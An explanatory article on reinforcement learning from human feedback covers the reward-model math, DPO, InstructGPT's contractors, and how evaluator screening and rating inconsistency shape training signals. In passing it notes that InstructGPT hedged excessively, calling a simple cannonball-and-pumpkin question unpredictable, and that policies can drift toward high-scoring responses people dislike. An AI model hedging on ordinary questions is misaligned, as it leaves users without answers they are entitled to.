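# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: whose judgments shape a model, and how far human judging can stretch

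## How comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Usually, people compare two responses from a language model to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts toward those that score well. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, and hundreds of millions of people now use assistants trained this way.

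Evaluators, often called annotators, labelers or raters in the literature, are the people who choose between responses. Each choice is a comparison. The request is the prompt, and the language model being trained is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action (here, every possible response).

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model simply continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how further training changes this, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone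 through RLHF and related steps, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Lambert thinks most of what RLHF adds is similarly a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in ability.

RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training. Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF has remained in heavy use. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, standard chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the alignment training for the company's Claude 4 model. Anthropic describes the goal of post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) as an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a written constitution, but that description doesn't specify how much of the judging people still do.

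### Why people compare

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a number, called the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine come with no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. If the formula is only approximate, the robot may find a way to satisfy it without doing what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but some behavior is too hard for them to demonstrate, for example when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. They can still recognize the behavior when they see it. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviors rather than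 rate them on a scale because, in some of their tasks, people found comparing easier and the results were just as useful for learning.

Their experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred the summaries of its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,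 Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to nearly anything OpenAI's customers typed in. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the output of the smallest, which also had 1.3 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

### From rankings to scores

InstructGPT is still the clearest example, since Ouyang and colleagues published the sizes and settings of nearly every step. They started with GPT-3 and had contractors write demonstrations, the responses they thought each prompt deserved. The model then learned to imitate these through supervised fine-tuning. This step matters because RLHF makes some of a model's responses more likely and others less likely, so the model must already be able to produce a decent one.

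Next, the fine-tuned model wrote between four and nine responses to each prompt, and one evaluator ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking made collecting comparisons faster. Evaluators could mark ties, which the researchers then dropped.

The third step turns the comparisons into a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters and removed its last layer, the one that produces probabilities for the next word. In its place they put a layer that produces a single number. The result takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. At the start of training the score means nothing. To give it meaning, the researchers need an assumption that connects scores to picks, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published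 in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, usually written σ(r_A − r_B). Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

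The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the score gap from the probability p that evaluators prefer A. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). At 50% the gap is 0. At 73% the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the gap is about 1. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.2. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4. Each equal increase in the gap therefore adds less agreement than the one before, and complete agreement would need an infinite gap.

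Training adjusts the reward model so that the picks in the data become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the evaluator chose y_w (the winner) over y_l (the loser) in response to prompt x, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

A reward model that gives the two responses equal scores has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. The loss falls to about 0.1 if the model scores the preferred response 2.2 higher, and rises to 2.3 if it scores the other response 2.2 higher. Training also pushes on the gap between the scores nine times as hard after the confident mistake as after the confident success.

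To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so most pairs have one pick and no percentage. The reward model estimates a figure like 73% by generalizing from similar pairs. Suppose the data contain a hundred pairs that the reward model treats as alike, and evaluators chose the first response in 73 of them and the second in 27. The average loss over the hundred is lowest when the first response scores 1 point higher, so training moves the scores toward that gap. The resulting estimates are far from exact. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their evaluators, the models predicted those same evaluators' choices 72.4% of the time.

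Both formulas use only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both scores changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss. The added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 2, because no comparison ever set one against the other. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, but this was a convention. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that this freedom does not harm training, because two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy. However, a comparison can't show how good either response is on its own, since picking the less bad of two bad answers is recorded in the same way as picking the better of two excellent ones.

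Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks the worse option goes to zero as the gap in reward between the two options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this plainly wrong, since people occasionally make mistakes however obvious the answer, and corrected for it by assuming that 10% of responses were random. The InstructGPT loss does not include this correction.

### Training against the score

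With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can begin, and from this point the training needs no people. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Left to itself, this would drive the policy toward whatever text happens to score highest, including text that no evaluator would like. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

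$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over responses generated by π. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

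Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are somewhat trustworthy. InstructGPT set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.02. Its final version also mixed in training on ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

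The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the procedure aims at:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every response the model could write, so developers cannot calculate the solution directly. They use reinforcement learning to approximate it instead.

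A weak penalty pushes the policy towards almost always writing the response that most evaluators prefer. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write responses A and B, and 73% of evaluators prefer A, so that the reward gap is 1. With β at 1, the exact solution makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, so the policy writes A in 73% of the cases where it writes either, which matches the evaluators' split. With β at 0.5, A's share rises to 88%. At 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and B almost disappears even though more than a quarter of evaluators preferred it. At InstructGPT's 0.02, the odds would be e^50 to 1, or about 5 × 10^21 to 1. That last figure shows the direction in which training pushes the model, not the finished model's odds, because a training run of limited length may end far from the exact solution and InstructGPT's extra training on ordinary text also changes the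 objective.

The formula also multiplies by the starting probability, so a response that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be turned around. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

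The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and only the gap between their scores matters, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the starting model and nothing else:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

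Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the reward-model loss but replaces a response's score with β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Developers can train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or new responses from the policy. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. Both methods use the same human input and the same Bradley–Terry assumption about what a choice between responses means.

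In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the match between the two methods in cases where the starting model strongly favors the response that evaluators rejected. DPO rewards the policy for improving on the starting model, so its loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. With a score gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the problem begins once the starting model is about 22,000 times likelier to write the rejected response. Ratios of this size need not be rare, because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of words. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives, which seems too strong. The cancellation above holds whichever response the starting model favors, and they grant that the exact RLHF solution would also favor the rejected response in these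 cases. Their analysis does show that a falling DPO loss doesn't prove a model has come to favor what its evaluators chose, and that a poor starting model can outweigh their judgments under either method.

### How much the rankings had to do

InstructGPT's training data show how the human work was spread over the steps.

| Step | Training prompts | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | a written response |
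| Comparisons | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none |

The rankings contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored every one.

Within a single run, the reward model scored only about as many responses as evaluators had already ranked, so it extended their judgments less than the table suggests. Evaluators had ranked four to nine responses per prompt, or between 133,000 and 299,000 in total. Christiano and colleagues extended human judgments much further, with contractors judging less than 1% of what the simulated agents did. InstructGPT benefited from reusing one reward model to train policies of three sizes, since each further run took computing time but no human hours. Reinforcement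 learning on the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. After release, there is no limit to how many answers the same judgments can shape, because the model keeps answering customers without anyone ranking its responses.

The reward signal depends on which responses the evaluators preferred. For InstructGPT, the evaluators were about 40 contractors following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values, so a customer elsewhere has reason to ask who did the judging. The judgments also may not hold for the responses the model learns to give. Most of the ranked responses came from the supervised model, but reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that model,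 toward higher-scoring responses that no evaluator has read. If it moves far enough, the score keeps rising while people's actual preference for the responses falls.

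## Who the evaluators are

The evaluator pool is everyone whose judgments enter a model's training. A developer determines who is in it by choosing where to recruit, which applicants to accept, and whose work to discard. The developer also tells them what a good response looks like, and these instructions determine how far evaluators may follow their own judgment.

### How OpenAI picked its contractors

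Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data labelers. This limited the pool to people who look for paid work online, and they also had to read English well because about 96% of the data was in English. The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with contractors who did the work full-time.

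Candidates took a screening test in four parts. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers asked this instead of hiring by demographics. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a grade of 6 on the writing, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice by judgment. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) note in *Structured Like a Language Model* that this process resembled the evaluators' later work, since OpenAI graded them against its researchers' standard before they graded the model.

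Testing whether candidates agree with the researchers screens out careless ones, but it can also screen out careful ones who hold different views. Suppose that 70 of 100 test items are uncontroversial, and every careful candidate gives the researchers' answer on 90% of them. On the other 30, candidates who share the researchers' outlook match them 80% of the time, and candidates with the opposite outlook 20%. The like-minded candidates score 87% overall and the others 69%, so a 75% cutoff rejects the second group even though both were equally careful. With only 10 contested items, the scores would be 89% and 83%, and both groups would pass. The effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the test is contested. A good share of OpenAI's test was, because people with different politics or upbringings disagree about what counts as sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates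 they turned away, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The contractors who passed followed instructions that the researchers wrote and kept revising, and they took hard cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests of the finished models. The same person could therefore rank a pair of responses differently in training and testing without having changed their mind. The researchers had also told evaluators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately.

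### How quality control makes a pool more uniform

Selection continues after hiring, because developers check the work as it comes in. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes two common checks. A developer can compare evaluators' answers with "gold" answers written by its own staff, which repeats the screening test on live work. Or it can measure inter-annotator agreement, how often evaluators give the same judgment on the same item.

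Screening evaluators by inter-annotator agreement works against minorities in the pool, even though it seems more neutral because the developer's opinion plays no part in it. Suppose 70% of evaluators answer a contested question one way and 30% the other. Two evaluators picked at random agree 58% of the time. Someone in the majority agrees with about 70% of colleagues and someone in the minority with about 30%, so a rule that drops low scorers drops the minority. Agreement on the question then rises to 100%, which looks like better data even though no evaluator has become better at judging.

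Some filtering is hard to avoid when people do repetitive work for pay. Coyne accepts agreement as a check when evaluators are supposed to apply the developer's standard or when the question has a right answer. But he argues that removing people who disagree with the developer defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what a community thinks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analyzed two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They regard much of the removed data as noise, and they may be right. But two developers who hired the same people could train toward different verdicts on nearly a fifth of these prompts if only one of them filtered out the inconsistent evaluators.

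Anthropic filtered much less in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Coyne recounts that it chose evaluators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It banned only a few whose work was very poor. The pool was still narrow because of how Anthropic recruited. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), Anthropic began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and picked the most prolific. All the evaluators lived in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a university degree.

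### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI sent its contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them replied.

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% |
| Ethnicity (several answers allowed) | Southeast Asian 52.6%, white 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black 10.5%, East Asian 5.3% |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
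| Age | Under 25: 26.3%; 25 to 34: 47.4%; 35 to 44 and 45 to 54: 10.5% each; 55 to 64: 5.3%; none older |
| Education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, doctorate 0% |

The survey had 19 respondents, so each person accounts for about 5 percentage points. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues write that their evaluators mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Filipinos and Americans together make up only 39% of the reported nationalities. The description fits if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia. The survey's ethnic categories did not include South Asian, so Bangladeshi respondents may have ticked the nearest category.

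None of the 19 team members who answered the survey disagreed that OpenAI paid them fairly. About half the team did not answer, and those who did may have been more content, so the result may not hold for the whole team.

The evaluators also had limited control over which questions they judged. About 80% of the prompts in the ranking data came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the customer base toward OpenAI's own networks.

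### The test with new evaluators

InstructGPT was trained on 40 people's choices and might have learned only their tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors. These held-out evaluators produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

The researchers also found that training evaluators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) and held-out evaluators 77.3% (±1.3). So the people OpenAI had not screened agreed with one another more often than the people it had picked partly for agreeing with its researchers. The two groups may have judged different material, so the gap doesn't prove that screening made people disagree more. But it also isn't evidence that screening made this team unusually uniform on ordinary prompts.

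In another experiment, the researchers split the original team of training evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested the models on the choices of the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as one evaluator's choice matches another's. For evaluators whose choices they had trained on, the models were right 72.4% of the time.

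These results rule out a model that fits only the quirks of a few individuals, but they can't show that people outside the vendors' workforce would agree. People whom Upwork and Scale AI don't reach, whether because of age, language or occupation, are missing from both groups. The held-out evaluators also had an easy comparison to make, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked. People with opposed politics can agree that a response that follows the request is better than one that doesn't.

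Contested prompts were also rare. Among the test prompts, 0.8% asked for a moral judgment and 11.2% for opinionated content. Even if two groups disagreed about every moral question, their overall preference rates would differ by less than a percentage point, which the margins of error would hide. A stronger test would recruit people by another route and report results on contested prompts separately. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that contested questions and broader groups of users need more study.

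### Contractors, experts, volunteers and users

OpenAI's researchers chose InstructGPT's evaluators one by one, but developers that buy comparisons from a data vendor leave much of that choice to the vendor. Lambert describes the process in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. The developer must first find a willing vendor, which can be difficult for newcomers because vendors are short of workers and favor large budgets and famous names. After signing, the two sides agree on instructions, typically a long document of priorities and special cases. The vendor then organizes the workers and delivers comparisons in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example. The early weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches.

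Under this arrangement the vendor selects the workers and the developer selects the data, but the developer can still influence who does the judging. If a vendor responds to rejected batches by reassigning the workers who produced them, the pool will drift toward the developer's taste, even though the developer never meets the workers. Anthropic divides the work similarly. According to Chalkidis, the company states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers.

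Some judgments need domain experts, such as mathematicians or programmers. InstructGPT's contractors generally had instructions to skip prompts beyond their expertise, which leaves the hardest questions without a judge. Developers can buy expert work from vendors, but Lambert says they have to book mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The vendor presumably decides who qualifies, using degrees, work history or a test. The developer can't easily check that decision, because it may be paying for experts in areas where its own staff can't write the gold answers. A pool of experts is also narrow in education and occupation, which does little harm when they judge whether a proof is correct but matters more when they choose between two medically accurate answers that differ in how bluntly they deliver bad news.

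On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, volunteers compare responses from two models and can declare a tie. Nobody screens them for agreement with a developer's staff before they vote, but they select themselves because they enjoy comparing chatbots or have another reason to do so. Arena is best known as a benchmark, so its votes affect training only if a developer uses them or trains toward a better ranking.

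Ordinary users could form the largest pool of evaluators. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses and asked which they prefer, and many products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. These evaluators are self-selected, because they choose to use the product and then choose to click. The developer decides who sees a side-by-side choice and which clicks to use. Lambert says some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to compare models. OpenAI trained on thumbs data for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so it doesn't fit the pairwise loss used for InstructGPT, but methods such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization can learn from it.

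Users also know what they meant by their question, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted. But people may favor a response that agrees with them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Anthropic's evaluators in 2022 and Meta's for Llama 2 wrote their own prompts too, so the problem extends beyond users.

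### What developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about evaluators dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis reviewed public documents, up to September 2025, for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed accounts of how they collected human judgments, and only for early models. He found nothing more about hiring or screening in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. Meta described a multi-step test for Llama 2's workers, which included checking their alignment with its guidelines on sensitive topics. Meta gave no headcount or demographics, and the test may have covered only the people who wrote example responses. Google wrote that it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not say whether these included comparisons. Alibaba's documents for its Qwen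 models contained nothing on how it hired or prepared evaluators.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Developers now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, their methods for human feedback may have changed little, and AI feedback has taken over part of the work. Since 2023, journalists have reported that companies outsource the human labor around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The companies don't acknowledge this in the documents Chalkidis examined.

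*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose across 100 items, including their sources of new human-generated data and the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall probably comes from stricter criteria for several items, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes. The list of companies also changed. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies no longer disclosed facts they had previously published, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

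Both surveys predate the system cards of 2026. Lambert's account covers that year, and he writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because vendors' default terms often prohibit releasing the data, so a developer that hopes to publish it has to negotiate permission before signing the contract. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

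## What a single judgment measures

Even if a developer disclosed everything about its evaluators, outsiders would still have to work out what the evaluators' choices mean. Training treats every choice the same way, whether the evaluator felt strongly, had no preference or clicked the wrong button.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the assumption behind this into three parts: the evaluator has a preference between the two responses, the task captures it, and when evaluators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal. Other researchers have mostly questioned the third part, because people with different values can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two and argue that they come first, since nobody can represent a person's preference fairly if the person doesn't have one.

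The whole assumption is roughly true for some comparisons, but not for many others. Suppose evaluators compare two summaries of a news story about a fire, and one summary gets the number of deaths wrong. Everyone understands the question in the same way and would give the same answer next week. The few wrong picks are accidents, so collecting more picks brings the developer closer to the right answer.

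### What can lie behind a pick

A genuine preference is one the evaluator would express again next month, or if the question were worded differently. For example, a person may want bad medical news delivered bluntly and pick the blunt response whenever the choice comes up. The developer should not correct or discard that preference, even if most other evaluators disagree.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people also often have no ready-made ranking of their options and construct one when asked. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one evaluator gave the same noncommittal reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" 87 points one time and 54 another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which impression came to mind. Such a score contains some information, but it depends on how the question was put. The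 solution is to ask differently, for example by having evaluators score balance and directness separately.

Sometimes there is no attitude behind an answer. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think the same thing happened when a PRISM evaluator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A better-worded question can't reveal an opinion the evaluator doesn't have, so the developer should let evaluators say they have no preference and leave those answers out of training.

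Two evaluators may also share values but understand the instructions differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one picks the more informative response and the other picks the more comforting one. Each would choose the same way every time, so repeating the question won't expose the problem. Hiring more evaluators won't fix it either, because they will also interpret the question in different ways. The developer has to find out how evaluators interpret "helpful", for instance by interviewing some of them, and then rewrite the instructions with concrete examples.

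Finally, evaluators sometimes slip. One PRISM reply repeated the user's question word for word, and an evaluator scored it 47 once and 1 another time, probably because they didn't read it properly when they gave it 47. Extra judgments do help here, provided that slips favor neither response. Developers can also plant items with an obvious answer to catch careless work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to score how similar two responses were, and included both planted and repeated items. People gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 cases, so they were paying attention. Yet when they saw an earlier pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, they repeated their exact overall score in only 16 of 24 cases. The changes were small, averaging a third of a point on a five-point scale.

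### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, they report that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. Their robustness check, with the same cutoffs, gives 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%), and they don't explain the difference. The higher rate fits better with their finding that the typical PRISM evaluator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs.

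They then took 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same exchange, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to slips and 1 to a genuine view that hadn't settled. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers called something a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it. Unsurprisingly, all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges ended up in that group. PRISM evaluators also scored replies in the course of a conversation, and someone who had just received poor advice might mark down even a polite reply to their thanks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 cases can't be used to estimate what share of all answers has no attitude behind it, because they include only people who changed their scores.

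The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words. For those three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by adjusting boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

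That is very likely a reaction to the wording, or a slip. Other pairs are less clear, and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent. In one, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps and doesn't include that condition. An evaluator could reasonably find the second more dangerous.

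### What filtering changes

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to score each evaluator, so that they could see how inconsistency affects a pool's verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how widely the same person's ratings varied across random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme are as scattered as if the theme didn't matter.

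The more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points. If the halves are equal in size, filtering out the less consistent one raises the pool's average rating by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

The effect on majority verdicts is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small pools by repeatedly drawing five evaluators for each prompt and checking whether most of them rated it above 50. The main text gives 18.6% as the share of verdicts that flip when only the more consistent half votes, but the appendix lists 17 of 150 prompts, which is 11.3%. Another 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the main text may have combined them. If so, the correct figure for filtering is 11.3%. Some of those flips would probably happen whichever half was removed, because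 close verdicts are sensitive to who votes. Removing a random half would have shown how many, but the simulation didn't include that test.

More fundamentally, the ratio can penalize people who judge carefully. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a sensible evaluator's ratings should vary within a theme. Imagine one evaluator who gives 90 to every prompt about children and 30 to every prompt about company data, whatever it asks for. Another gives 90 to dangerous requests and 10 to harmless ones, whatever the subject. Both follow a rule perfectly, but the first gets a ratio of 0 and the second gets a ratio of about 1, if the themes contain a similar mix of prompts. Filtering would then keep the first evaluator and drop the second, who judged more carefully. This problem might also partly explain why "consistent" evaluators gave higher ratings, if many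 of them were reacting to sensitive subjects as such.

Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes which opinions remain in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A filtered pool could therefore have much the same demographics as the original and still give stricter verdicts. That would be an improvement only if the stricter verdicts were right. Consistency can't show that they are, because someone who calls every request harmful is also consistent.

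Their analysis also gives a reason to look at the questions before dropping evaluators. About half of the variation in the ratio that traits didn't explain was between harm themes, and only 11% was between evaluators. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### When wavering still carries information

Economists have long used random-utility models, in which an option's appeal to a person has a fixed part and a random part that changes with each choice. The person therefore usually picks the option they like better, but not always. The Bradley–Terry model is one of these. If two options' scores differ by 1, the model predicts that people will pick the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. On this reading, a non-attitude is a score gap of zero, and the method already accounts for inconsistent answers.

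Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a sufficiently rich model of noise could fit any pattern of inconsistency. But they argue that it would hide whether an answer is uninformative or is informative as long as the wording stays the same, which the developer needs to know. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms was associated with lower harm ratings, whereas ordinary noise would push ratings up and down equally. The argument about wording is stronger than the one about direction, which depends on the doubtful ratio. If a phrase pushes most evaluators the same way, their picks agree, and a model that infers noise from disagreement will count the phrase's effect as a real preference.

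Still, discarding every inconsistent answer would waste a lot of information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared pairs of replies to their own past questions. One reply in each pair used stored personal information and the other didn't. Ten of the users judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With ten people and only 29 "slightly better" pairs, 59% can't be distinguished from chance. But a lower rate for weak preferences is what one would expect if those preferences were real but easily reversed.

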